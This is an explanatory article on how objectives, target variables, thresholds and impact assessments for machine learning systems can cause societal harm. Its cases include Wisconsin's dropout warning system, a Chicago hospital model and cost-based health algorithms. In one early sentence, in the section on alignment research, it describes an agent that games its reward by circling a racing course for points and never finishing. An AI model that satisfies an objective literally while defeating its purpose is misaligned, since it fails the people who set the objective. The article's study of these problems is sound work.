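# Setting Objectives for AI Systems to Avoid Societal Harm, and Measuring the Harm That Remains

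## What an objective is and what counts as societal harm

In machine learning, an objective is the quantity that developers set a system to maximise or minimise. The developers of a spam filter might have it minimise the number of emails it sorts wrongly, and engineers at a video site might have their system maximise the minutes people spend watching. The quantity is a proxy for something people want, such as a usable inbox or a satisfied viewer, and a system can score well on it while leaving people worse off. Some of the resulting harm is to identifiable individuals, while societal harm is damage to groups, institutions or shared conditions, such as trust in public services, and may not show in any single person's case.

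Research on this subject comes from several fields. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) reviews earlier work on fairness and on data mining, the search for useful patterns in large stores of records. In 2016, for example, Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst examined data-mining practice in terms of American anti-discrimination law. Fairness researchers defined mathematical conditions for a classifier to meet, such as identifying the same share of true cases in every group. Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, came to the problem through misspecified objectives, which a system can satisfy literally without achieving their purpose. An agent rewarded for points in a racing game may learn to circle the course collecting them and never finish. *Setting the Right Objectives*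 (2022), a chapter in a data science textbook, includes among the main difficulties unclear aims, the balance of benefits among the people affected, fairness and manipulation.

### From a purpose to an action

In 2012, Wisconsin's education department launched the Dropout Early Warning System, a computer system that schools use to find struggling pupils who need help. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluated it with nearly a decade of state data. Nevada uses a similar score to direct money to schools. To turn the wish to help pupils into actual help, people have to choose, in turn, a purpose, a construct, a target variable, a score, a threshold and a decision, and each choice can introduce a different harm.

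The *purpose* is the aim in ordinary words, here to help pupils who struggle. People can disagree even about this. One official may want more diplomas, while another may want poor districts to have what rich ones have. Education Week (2024) reported that work on school funding formulas goes ahead "without widespread agreement on the goal". A team that doesn't choose between these aims will still end up serving one of them, and may fail the pupils whom another would have covered.

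A pupil's need for help is a *construct*, meaning it can't be observed directly, so who counts as needing help depends on how it is defined. Nevada's legislators defined an at-risk pupil as one among the fifth of pupils "most in need" of extra help to graduate, according to the Nevada Department of Education's *The Use of GRAD Score to Identify At-Risk Weighted Funding*. Under this definition, a fifth of pupils are at risk every year, however well or badly the schools do. In a year when more pupils need help, some can fall outside the definition even though they need it as much as those who were included the year before.

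The *target variable* is the recorded quantity that the model learns to predict. In Wisconsin's model, it is on-time graduation, which is a proxy for need because need itself cannot be measured. The proxy misses some need, because a pupil who will graduate on time counts as a success even if they have learned very little.

To train a model, Wisconsin's developers supply more than 40 facts about each past pupil, including test scores, race, family income and school size, along with whether that pupil graduated on time. Learning algorithms adjust the model to reduce its *loss*, a number that grows with its errors, as far as they can. For each new pupil, the model produces a *score* between 0 and 1, the estimated probability of graduating on time. An ordinary loss is an average over all pupils, so a model can have a low loss and still make more mistakes about a small group. The records are also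 old, because the developers have to wait for pupils to finish school. The eighth-grade model for 2020–21 used records of pupils who had been in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16.

A *threshold* turns the score into a category. Wisconsin set its threshold at 0.785, with a margin of about 0.03 either way. Pupils whose scores stay below the threshold even with the margin added are labeled high risk, those whose scores stay above it even with the margin subtracted are labeled low risk, and the rest are labeled moderate. About 11 percent of pupils are labeled high risk and 6 percent moderate. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) explains that thresholds can come from a budget or from weighing the harms of the two kinds of mistake. Wisconsin's officials chose theirs to balance the number of pupils in each category. The harm at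 this link falls on people just on the wrong side of the threshold. *Understanding the At-Risk Indicator* (Tanner, Krausen and colleagues, 2025) reports that in Nevada, a pupil in the lowest fifth of scores brought the local school district an extra $3,294 in fiscal year 2025. A pupil just above that cutoff brought none of this funding. The Nevada Independent reported that the state's count of at-risk pupils has fallen to about a quarter of what it once was, while the extra money for each has risen from about $300 to almost $3,000.

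The last step is the *decision*, which in Wisconsin belongs mostly to school counsellors, who use the labels to sort new ninth-graders. The department recommends that they start with the high-risk group but does not require it, and the label brings no tutoring or money. Perdomo and colleagues compared pupils just either side of the threshold, who differ in little except their label. They estimated that changing a pupil's label from moderate to high risk raised the chance of on-time graduation by about 5 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −2 to 12, so the label may have had no effect. Privacy International's *Wisconsin schools use early warning system to identify potential dropouts* relays a finding by the news site The Markup that the system may be worsening teachers' impressions of pupils, especially pupils of colour. Even a counsellor who acts on every label may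 not prioritise the pupils who would benefit most from help, because they are not necessarily the ones at highest risk.

### Counting the mistakes

The Wisconsin figures show how developers usually describe a model's errors. The table applies to 1,000 imaginary pupils the shares and graduation rates that Perdomo and colleagues report. Their percentages are rounded, and the totals imply a graduation rate of 93 percent while the state's is around 90, so the counts are approximate.

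| Label | Pupils | Did not graduate on time | Graduated on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 110 | 33 | 77 |
| Moderate risk | 60 | 10 | 50 |
| Low risk | 830 | 25 | 805 |
| All | 1,000 | 68 | 932 |

If the school acts only on the high-risk label, the 77 high-risk pupils who graduate on time are *false positives*, or wrong alarms. The 35 pupils with other labels who do not graduate on time are *false negatives*, or missed cases. The school finds just under half of the pupils who do not graduate on time, and seven in ten of its alarms are wrong. If it also acts on the moderate label, it finds ten more of these pupils but raises 50 more wrong alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how the school responds to an alarm, since an unneeded hour of tutoring harms a pupil much less than stigma does.

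Accuracy is a poor guide here. Acting on the high-risk label sorts 888 of the 1,000 pupils correctly, whereas a rule that flagged nobody would sort 932 correctly and help no one. Also, some of the 77 flagged pupils who graduated may have done so because the label brought them help, yet they appear in the table as errors.

Researchers often report the *AUC* (area under the curve), the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Here that means giving a pupil who will not graduate on time a higher risk than one who will. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The three labels in the table give about 0.75, counting ties as half. Perdomo and colleagues found 0.80 for the finer-grained scores, while earlier work on the system had estimated 0.86. The AUC doesn't reflect where the threshold is set or how much harm each kind of mistake does, so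 two systems with the same AUC can miss different children.

*Calibration* is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If scores are calibrated, about 90 percent of the pupils given a 90 percent chance of graduating should graduate. Wisconsin's scores are poorly calibrated because they consistently understate pupils' chances. Perdomo and colleagues call this benign for a school working down a ranked list, which needs only the order to be right. But the understatement is larger for some groups than for others. Among pupils whose true graduation rate was 80 percent, White pupils had scores of around 0.35 and non-White pupils close to 0.6. Both scores are labeled high-risk, but a school with tutors for only the first pupils on the list would reach the White pupils first, even though both groups were at equal risk. It is still unclear whether this has widened the gap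 in Wisconsin's graduation rates.

### Seven sources of harm

The right repair for a fault depends on where the fault came from. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) illustrates this with an imagined medical researcher whose heart-attack detector misses more women than men. She adds records of women who had heart attacks and retrains the model, and it improves. A co-worker tries the same repair on a hiring model that rates women poorly, but it doesn't help, because the model learned from people's ratings of candidates and the added ratings reflect the same prejudice. Describing both problems as "biased data" would be accurate, but too general to identify a repair for either.

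The 2019 version listed six sources of harm. The revision added learning bias.

| Source | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | The data reflect the world accurately, and the world is unjust | Software trained on news text ties "nurse" to women and "engineer" to men |
| Representation bias | The sample has too little of some group | About 45 percent of a standard image set came from the United States and 1 percent from China |
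| Measurement bias | The proxy is poor, or differs between groups | Arrests stand in for crime where police watch some communities more closely |
| Aggregation bias | One model serves groups that need different ones | General language tools misread the tweets of young people in Chicago gangs, where a seeming threat may be a rap lyric |
| Learning bias | The training objective worsens gaps between groups | Developers shrink a model to save space, and it loses accuracy on rare cases |
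| Evaluation bias | The test data do not resemble the users | Dark-skinned women made up 7.4 and 4.4 percent of two common face-analysis test sets |
| Deployment bias | People use the system for something else | Judges use a score for the risk of reoffending to help set the length of a sentence |

In the school example, measurement bias enters when on-time graduation stands in for need, learning bias enters in the loss, and deployment bias enters at the decision. Nevada may be a case of deployment bias, because it uses the score to allocate money, whereas schools in several states use the same company's score to pick out pupils for attention, according to a second Education Week report (2024). A score can be good enough to start a conversation with a pupil but still be hard to budget with. Tanner and colleagues found that the number of at-risk pupils in Nevada stayed fairly steady between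 2022/23 and 2023/24, but which pupils were in the group changed a good deal.

### Hazards and kinds of harm

Safety engineers distinguish a dangerous condition from the injury it can cause. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) applies their terms to AI. An *attribute* is an observable property of a system, such as how a lender's approvals are distributed across groups. A *criterion* is the standard people judge the attribute by, such as equal approval rates. When the attribute does not meet the criterion, there is a *hazard*, which means that harm is possible even if nobody has been hurt yet. The *harm* is what someone then experiences, such as being refused a loan.

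The distinction is useful because the same hazard can hurt different people in different settings. Nevada's score marks 46 percent of Black pupils and 9 percent of White pupils as at risk. That gap is a hazard under a criterion of equal rates. But a mark in Nevada brings in money, so needy pupils the score misses are more likely to lose out. In Wisconsin, where schools receive a list with a red code for each high-risk pupil, the same gap would hurt the marked pupils most.

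Rismani and colleagues sort harms into five kinds. Allocative harm withholds resources or opportunities, as when a lender's model rejects people who would have repaid. Representational harm demeans or stereotypes a group. In The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), Black students from Wisconsin describe their shock at learning that their skin colour had counted towards a "high risk" label. That injury would remain even if every label had brought extra tutoring. Quality-of-service harm means a product works worse for some people, like the heart-attack detector that misses women. Interpersonal harm damages relationships, for instance between a pupil and a teacher who has seen the pupil's "high risk" label. Social system harm affects institutions and the conditions of shared life, and it is the hardest of the five to find by examining cases individually.

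### Individual harm and harm to society

In *Beyond the individual*, the legal scholar Smuha (2021) distinguishes individual, collective and societal harm using the example of a face recognition system that discriminates against people of colour. Each person it wrongs suffers an individual harm, and the sum of those wrongs is a collective harm to the group. She defines societal harm as a setback to an interest that everyone shares. In this example, it is the interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally, which even people the system never scans share. People often use the term more loosely to include harm to groups.

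Societal harm from AI is usually compared to pollution. *AI Harms are Societal, Not Just Individual* (Thomas and Bartolo, 2022) describes a chemical plant that releases waste into the air once a week. Many of the neighbours do not know they are breathing it. A neighbour who develops asthma cannot easily show that the plant caused it, since genes and other exposures also play a part. A single release may do little harm, but years of releases may do a great deal, including to people in other towns and people not yet born. European environmental law addresses this by letting members of the public demand information and challenge official decisions without first proving that they were injured.

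Thomas and Bartolo also give an example of both levels of harm. When American authorities began checking claims for unemployment benefit with ID.me, a face identification service, the software failed to recognise a man named Bill Baine, who went months without his money. The number of people receiving benefits fell by 40 percent in three weeks. This drop doesn't show how many people were harmed, because some of those who stopped receiving benefits were presumably fraudsters and nobody knows how many were not. The societal harm is the hours the public spends on hold and a loss of trust in public services that is difficult to restore.

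Harm of this sort can build up without anyone breaking a rule. *Collective Societal Risks* (2026), from Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), describes how many individually lawful design and optimisation decisions together shape what whole populations read and do. The board makes a stronger case that the law has a gap than it does for the size of the damage, and it concedes that evidence of effects on trade, its own field, is still limited. Smuha also finds such damage harder to measure than pollution. People can see an oil spill and sample the air, but damage to equality or the rule of law is slow, intangible and hard to trace to a cause. She suggests breaking such interests into parts that assessors can rate, as the World Justice Project does for countries in its Rule of Law Index.

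## Stating the purpose and deciding whether to build

Harm to society is hard to trace once a system is running, so it makes sense to look for it before training a model. At the end of 2017, data scientists at the University of Chicago's hospital system began work on a model to predict how long patients would stay. Marshall Chin, a professor of health-care ethics, describes the plan in UChicago Medicine's *How to make software algorithms for health care fair and equal*. The hospital would assign case managers to the patients most likely to leave early, to clear away anything that might delay their discharge. Adding patients' zip codes made the model more accurate. But patients from poor and mostly African American neighbourhoods tended to stay longer, so the extra help would have gone mainly to richer, whiter patients.

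Chin recalls that the analysts were horrified. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* (Gichoya, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) reports that the hospital dropped the model before deployment, and describes the model's purpose as maximising throughput, the number of patients who pass through the hospital's beds. Chin told Nordling, in *A fairer way forward for AI in health care*, that the initial goal was efficiency and that the design did not explicitly take fairness into account.

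The zip codes made the flaw in the plan easier to see, but removing them would not have fixed it. Case managers would still have gone to the patients with the shortest predicted stays, and a model using only clinical data could well have picked out many of the same people.

### Five things to write down

Researchers have written questions for teams to answer before they build. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) proposes questions about whether the prediction task is legitimate and whether the data suit it. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) lists 27 questions. A team can address many of the same issues in five steps, shown here for the Chicago hospital.

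1. State the problem without naming a model. "Some patients who are well enough to go home are still in hospital" is a problem. "We need to predict length of stay" is already a choice of solution, and it shuts out others, such as hiring more case managers.
2. List who is affected, including people who will never use the system. In Chicago that means the patients who get a case manager, the patients who don't, the relatives who look after them at home, and the people waiting for a bed.
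3. Say what action will follow a prediction. Had the team written "patients with the shortest predicted stays will get extra help", a colleague might have asked why those patients needed it.
4. Name the harms to avoid, in terms that somebody could check. One is that poorer patients get less of the case managers' time than equally ill richer ones. Another is that patients go home too early and have to come back.
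5. Write the conditions under which the project stops, and name a person who can stop it. The team might agree to stop if the records lack the outcome it cares about, if a simple rule works as well as the model, or if the help would go to those who need it least.

Writing down a system's purpose may show that the purpose itself is the problem. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, discuss American universities that predict how large a discount each applicant needs to enrol. A university can split one $20,000 scholarship for a poor student into four $5,000 discounts for wealthy students who would otherwise go elsewhere, and collect an extra $240,000 in fees over four years. A more accurate model would only make the university better at shifting aid from poor students to wealthy ones.

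### Predictions and the actions that follow them

A team needs to name the action because a correct prediction can still lead to a useless action. Wang and colleagues give the example of a student who is moving to another city and is therefore likely to drop out. Extra help with schoolwork will not keep that student enrolled.

Liu and colleagues express the difference in the notation of causal inference. X is what the hospital staff know about a patient, and Y is the number of days the patient stays. Y(0) is the stay without a case manager and Y(1) is the stay with one. The hospital observes only one of the two for any patient. The expected stay without help is E[Y(0) | X], where E means the average over patients with the same X. The expected benefit of help is E[Y(0) − Y(1) | X], the average number of days a case manager saves those patients. The example of three imaginary patients shows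 how far apart the expected stay and the expected benefit can be.

| Patient | Expected days without a case manager | Expected days with one | Days saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had minor surgery, family at home | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Recovering well, nobody at home | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| In intensive care | 20 | 20 | 0 |

If the hospital has one case manager to assign, the Chicago plan picks the patient who had minor surgery and is about to leave anyway. A rule based on the longest expected stay picks the patient in intensive care, whom a case manager cannot help go home sooner. A rule based on how many days a case manager would save picks the patient with nobody at home.

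Estimating the benefit is harder than predicting the stay. The hospital could assign case managers at random for a while and compare the results. Otherwise it has to assume that past assignments depended only on facts in the records, and that among patients of every kind, some had a case manager and some did not. Liu and colleagues warn that these assumptions often fail in practice, for instance when an official acts on an impression of someone's manner. They accept that an institution may have good reason to help the neediest first, even if others would gain more, but want it to make that choice openly.

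Past actions can distort an ordinary prediction too. Wang and colleagues describe a model of hospital readmission that rated patients with asthma as lower risk. Hospitals had been sending these patients to intensive care, where better treatment reduced their risk. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed intensive care could have withheld the treatment that was keeping asthma patients well.

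Jon Kleinberg and his co-authors have argued that many policy decisions need only a prediction. Carrying an umbrella has no effect on the rain, for example, so a forecast is enough to decide whether to take one. Their main practical example is hip and knee replacement under Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older people, because the operation does little good for a patient who soon dies. They calculate that giving the operations of the riskiest tenth of patients to healthier ones would avert 10,512 futile operations. It would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would not have died, so nearly four in five of the displaced patients would lose their place because of a wrong prediction. The exchange might still be worthwhile, since other patients would get those operations. But that depends on how much each patient gains from surgery and how much risk they are willing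 to take, and a forecast of deaths measures neither. Wang and colleagues say they have not come across a real problem as simple as the umbrella.

### How a question changes during a project

Even a carefully written purpose can change once work begins. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* is based on fieldwork at a large American e-commerce company, where one of the paper's two authors worked as a data scientist from June to November 2017 while studying the data science team. The study draws on more than 50 interviews and 400 pages of notes, and all its names are pseudonyms. CarCorp, one of the company's subsidiaries, collected the details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan and sold those details to dealers as leads. Its project manager wanted to improve the quality of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

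The staff first had to agree on what a good lead was. Some thought it depended on the person's salary, and others on whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They settled on a person whom the dealer could finance. Dealers had different approval rules, so the task became matching each person with the dealer most likely to finance them. But few dealers told CarCorp whom they had approved, and the data scientists said they could not match people to dealers without that information.

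The business analysts then turned to credit scores, which strongly influence dealers' decisions. CarCorp could not legally get exact scores from the credit bureaus without each person's consent. It had approximate ranges for only about a tenth of its leads and hoped to predict the rest, but its suppliers used overlapping ranges, which made the records hard to combine. Market research and word of mouth in the business suggested that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances, so the analysts simplified the task to predicting whether someone's score was above or below 500.

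Many people scored between 476 and 525, which could put them on either side of the cutoff, and in that range the model did little better than chance. Free tax data did not help. The team considered buying better data but could not tell whether it would be useful without buying it first. Two months later the company halted the project.

These seemingly technical changes affected who stood to gain. Under the matching plan, almost everyone had a chance of reaching some dealer, although dealers would have kept getting the kinds of customer they already favoured. Under the 500 cutoff, people below it might never have reached a dealer, even though some dealers may have lent to people like them before. But the cutoff might also have brought dealers customers they had previously overlooked. Passi and Barocas do not think either version is plainly fairer. They report that the staff never explicitly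 debated the ethics of the system, and that business needs, cost and the available data shaped the question far more than ethics did. The project ended because the model was inaccurate.

This account describes one project in detail, although Passi and Barocas saw similar dynamics in several others at the company. It suggests that whenever a team changes what its model predicts, it should return to its written purpose and check again who gains and who loses. A single ethics review at the start would have covered the matching plan, which CarCorp had dropped by the time it was training models.

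### Involving the people affected

The CarCorp discussions involved managers, analysts and data scientists, but the account mentions no borrowers. Participatory methods involve the people a system will affect, ideally while the question is still open. Chin recommends including patients when hospitals design algorithms. *Participatory Problem Formulation for Fairer Machine Learning Through Community Based System Dynamics* (Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2020) proposes a more formal method, in which community members work with modellers to diagram and test their beliefs about what causes what.

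The group usually begins with a *causal loop diagram*. An arrow with a plus sign joins two quantities that rise and fall together, and an arrow with a minus sign joins two that move in opposite directions. In a lending example, loan payments raise a group's average credit score and defaults lower it. A higher score brings that group more loans, and more loans mean more borrowers. The diagram makes it easier to see how one refusal can lead to more, because people who cannot get a loan cannot build a record of repaying one.

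The group can then turn this into a *stock and flow diagram*, which separates quantities that accumulate, such as the number of borrowers, from the rates at which they grow or shrink, such as the number of people defaulting each year. Adding numbers turns the diagram into a computer simulation, in which the group can try out a policy and watch its effects over time. The diagram also has a boundary, beyond which nothing is modeled. In the lending example, people who default leave the model and have no further effect on it. A participant who had once defaulted might point out that defaulting has later consequences, and the group could add them. The method also aims to teach participants to build such models themselves, rather than only supply information to the experts.

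Community groups have used the method in public health, ecology and social work, but Martin and colleagues report no trial of it in a machine learning project. They think that if African American patients had participated, the developers of a widely used health algorithm would probably not have treated past spending as a measure of medical need. This is a plausible guess about one case, since those patients would have known about barriers to care that the spending records do not show. A company can also listen to participants and then ignore what they say.

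### The case for not building

Wang and colleagues argue that teams should abandon some projects. They object to what they call predictive optimization, in which an organisation uses machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then uses the prediction to make a decision about that person. They illustrate their objections with an imaginary American state that replaces its minimum driving age with a prediction of each applicant's risk of an accident.

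Accidents are rare, so the state's developers use speeding offences as a proxy. Their records include nobody under 16. Wealth and neighbourhood predict risk, so the state refuses more applicants from poor areas, and some families move house to improve their children's chances. Teenagers who fail cannot appeal effectively, because nobody can explain the decision to them. Those who pass come to believe they are safe drivers and take more risks. A more basic limit, according to Wang and colleagues, is that some events in people's lives, including some crimes, happen on the spur of the moment and cannot be predicted from any data.

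Wang and colleagues group these problems into seven objections and test them against eight real systems, including tools that rate defendants, job applicants and borrowers. They chose the eight from 47 systems they found by reviewing 387 reports, articles and web pages. They found at least partial evidence that every objection applied to every system. Much of this evidence is indirect, because some developers publish very little and the researchers had to rely on similar systems or their own analysis. They also chose systems used for important decisions, so their results do not show how common these problems are in less important uses.

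Wang and colleagues mainly want to shift the burden of proof from critics, who now have to show that a system does harm, to developers. They would presume that such systems are illegitimate until their developers have answered each objection. They would ask less of a travel agency that predicts who might want a holiday than of a court that decides whom to keep in jail before trial, because the stakes are higher in court and a defendant cannot choose another one.

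Some projects have already been rejected partly because they predicted poorly and created bad incentives. Officials in the American organ transplant system considered a score that would direct donated kidneys to the patients expected to gain the most years of life from them. Two problems contributed to the proposal's rejection. The score's AUC was only 0.68, so it would have put about a third of patient pairs in the wrong order. It would also have given patients a reason to neglect their kidneys, because someone whose kidneys failed at a younger age would have had a better chance of a transplant.

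Wang and colleagues suggest several alternatives. Courts can remind defendants of their hearing dates, which reduces missed appearances without prediction. A university or research funder can hold a partial lottery, drawing at random from everyone who meets a minimum standard. Public bodies can also use simple published categories. When COVID-19 vaccines were scarce, American states gave priority by age, occupation and health. People could understand, debate and plan around this order, which would have been much harder with an individual risk score.

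### Whether existing decisions are worse

Defenders of prediction reply that the decisions a model would replace may be worse. Wang and colleagues concede that human judgment is inconsistent, costly and often biased. Written rules also have faults. Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang, who have studied how American agencies ration help, call the system that would exist without a model the "bureaucratic counterfactual". They found that the priority categories for housing vouchers loosely mix ideas about who is deserving, who has local ties and who is ill, and that agencies had not formally specified what the vouchers should achieve. Interest groups can also lobby for their own category, and agencies rarely test whether their rules work.

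The field evidence collected by Liu and colleagues is mixed. In a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, data-guided advising raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. In New Jersey, fewer people were in jail awaiting trial after the state introduced a risk score in 2017, but the effect of such scores is hard to separate from that of wider reforms. Wang and colleagues point to less encouraging results. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a tool for deciding which families to investigate for child maltreatment made more racially unequal recommendations than those made before it was introduced. COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, was no more accurate than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice. A formula using two facts about each defendant did almost as well as COMPAS, which used 137.

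The reply is a good answer to anyone who assumes that leaving things alone is harmless. But it does not show that any particular model is an improvement, and the COMPAS result suggests that there are options besides a judge's intuition and a complex model. A developer who relies on this argument should have to compare the model with both current decisions and a simple rule that anyone can read. The team can add a stopping condition that ends the project if the model does not clearly beat both.

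### Impact assessments and the law

An *algorithmic impact assessment* is a formal document in which an organisation answers many of these questions before it uses a system. Canada's federal government has required one since 2020 under its Directive on Automated Decision-Making. Officials complete a questionnaire about the decision, the data and the people affected, and their answers put the system on one of four levels. At the top two levels, a human must make the final decision.

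Under the European Union's AI Act, an organisation's duties depend largely on a system's *intended purpose*, which is the use the provider intends for it, including the context and conditions of use. The provider is the company that develops the system or markets it as its own. Its instructions, technical documents and sales material all count as evidence of the intended purpose, so a company that advertises a tool for hiring cannot then claim that the tool was not intended for hiring.

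A system's purpose helps to decide whether it is "high-risk". Annex III of the Act lists particular uses in eight areas, including education, employment and essential services. One of these uses is assessing people's creditworthiness or establishing their credit scores. If CarCorp had been a European company, its plan to predict credit scores would probably have counted as this use, while its earlier plan to match people with dealers would have been more debatable. The Act also covers changes of purpose after a sale. *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026) explains that a *deployer*, an organisation that uses a system, takes on the provider's duties if it puts someone else's system to a high-risk use.

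Article 27 of the Act requires public bodies, and some private firms such as lenders, to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use most Annex III systems. They have to describe how they will use the system, whom it is likely to affect, what harm it could do to them, how people will oversee it, and what will happen if the harm occurs.

As of December 2026, this duty does not yet apply. The EU amended the Act this year, and the high-risk rules for Annex III uses will now start on 2 December 2027, according to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026). Other high-risk rules follow in August 2028. The duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system took effect on schedule, on 2 August 2026. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, the whole law will take full effect in 2028. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*,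 Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, complains that the amendments only delay those demands. Meanwhile, data protection law already requires European teams to carry out an assessment when their use of personal data is likely to put people's rights at high risk.

An organisation can complete an assessment properly and still miss the harm. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (2021), by Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and colleagues, compares these assessments with older kinds from other fields. It argues that assessors construct "impacts" to have something to evaluate, so an impact is a proxy for harm. Organisations may then choose impacts that suit their existing metrics but are far removed from what people experience. The Chicago hospital could have reported a shorter average stay and a small prediction error while poorer patients waited for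 someone to arrange their care at home.

Metcalf and colleagues want assessors to work with affected communities and several kinds of experts to define impacts as close as possible to the actual harm. They also want assessments to let somebody outside the project demand changes. For a hospital, this could mean counting case managers' hours by neighbourhood, asking discharged patients what went wrong, and checking the list of possible harms against public records of past AI incidents. According to UChicago Medicine, the analysts in Chicago went on to work with the hospital's diversity and equity committee and championed formal checks on how new algorithms would affect different groups of patients.

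## Choosing what the system predicts

Once a team has decided to build a system, it has to choose a target variable for the model. Even people trained in machine learning find this difficult. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (Black, Naidu and colleagues, 2023) describes an exercise with 37 students on a graduate course who had all taken a machine learning class. Each group picked a field and described a prediction task in it. In the organ transplant group, some students wrote that the task was to decide who should receive an organ, while others wrote that it was to predict who would receive one at a given hospital. Hospital records can be used only for the second task. A model trained on them would learn whom the hospital has tended to choose, whether or not those choices were good.

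### What data can test and what they cannot

Guo, Gotz and Wang (2026), in *Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables*, describe the choice with a few symbols. The construct is Y*, for example how much extra care a patient needs. Nobody has recorded Y*. The hospital does have a set of recorded outcomes, U, such as each patient's bills, emergency visits and diagnoses for a given year. The team writes a rule, g, that turns these into a target:

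Y = g(U)

The rule can be as simple as "add up the year's bills", or it can combine several records, as in "a stay in hospital or at least two emergency visits". The model, f, then estimates Y from the predictors X, which are the facts available when the hospital has to decide:

Ŷ = f(X)

Developers can test f because their records hold both X and Y. They train the model on some patients, run it on others and compare its predictions with what happened. Testing g in the same way would mean comparing Y with Y*, and there is no Y* to compare it with. If the construct and the target are on the same scale, the error that matters to a patient has two parts:

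Y* − f(X) = (Y* − Y) + (Y − f(X))

An ordinary accuracy test measures only the second part, so a team can nearly eliminate that part and still be badly wrong about what patients need.

The first part does less damage if it is random, because errors in opposite directions tend to cancel out when a model learns from many records. *Label bias* means the error follows a pattern. Suppose medical bills understate rural patients' needs by $1,000 a year on average, because these patients live far from a clinic and go less often. A model that predicts bills perfectly will understate their needs by the same amount, and collecting more bills will not help. Similar errors can arise when a diagnostic model learns from doctors' judgments, or a misinformation model from fact-checkers' ratings.

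### Health costs as a stand-in for need

The best-known case of label bias comes from American hospitals. Many run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to choose the patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied one widely used commercial tool. They obtained its scores for primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, along with the patients' bills, diagnoses and laboratory results. They compared 6,079 patients who identified as Black with 43,539 who identified as White. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above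 the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider enrolling their patients who scored above the 55th.

At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that, at a given score, Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes, worse kidney function and more anaemia.

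Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated a hospital without this gap. They took a White patient just above the threshold and a Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. Black patients' share of the group above the 97th percentile rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The simulation used conditions recorded during the year the score was supposed to predict, so no model could have used them to make the prediction. The 46.5 percent therefore indicates how large the gap was, and a better model might not reach it.

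The tool's developers had left race out of the predictors. The gap came from the target, each patient's total medical costs in the coming year. Black and White patients with similar scores went on to have similar costs. At the median score, costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. Among the top 5 percent of scores, they were $35,541 and $34,059. A team that checked the score's calibration by race against recorded costs would therefore have found little wrong.

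But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They had lower costs for surgery and specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. All the patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues consider other explanations. Poorer patients may lack transport or be unable to leave work, and some Black patients distrust the health system for historical reasons. Doctors may also treat them differently. In one randomised trial, Black patients took up more preventive care when they saw a Black doctor.

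The count of chronic conditions is also a proxy, because it includes only conditions that somebody diagnosed. Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, warn that a negative label can mean nobody tested the patient. If doctors underdiagnosed Black patients, the true gap in health was larger than the recorded 4.8 to 3.8.

### Training the model on a different target

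Predicting costs was a defensible choice. One aim of the programmes is to save money, and when the Society of Actuaries compared ten leading algorithms, it judged them by how well they predicted costs. But Obermeyer and colleagues point out that the programmes work mainly by preventing emergencies, and that they increase spending on primary care. This suggests other targets, such as avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays) or the number of chronic conditions that flare up during the year.

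They trained three new models on two-thirds of the data, changing only the target, and tested them on the remaining third. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
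| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own target, but none did badly on the others. In each of the three performance columns, the best and worst models differ by at most 4.4 percentage points, but Black patients' share of the group almost doubles from the first model to the last. A team that looked only at performance could easily treat the choice of target as a minor technical matter.

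Doctors made many of the final enrolment decisions, so they could have corrected the tool's errors. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black. Random enrolment within each band of scores would have produced 18.3 percent, a difference that chance could easily explain. Giving the same number of places to the patients with the worst predicted health would have raised the share to 29.2 percent. The doctors' decisions did little to correct the errors, perhaps because the score had already shaped the list they started from.

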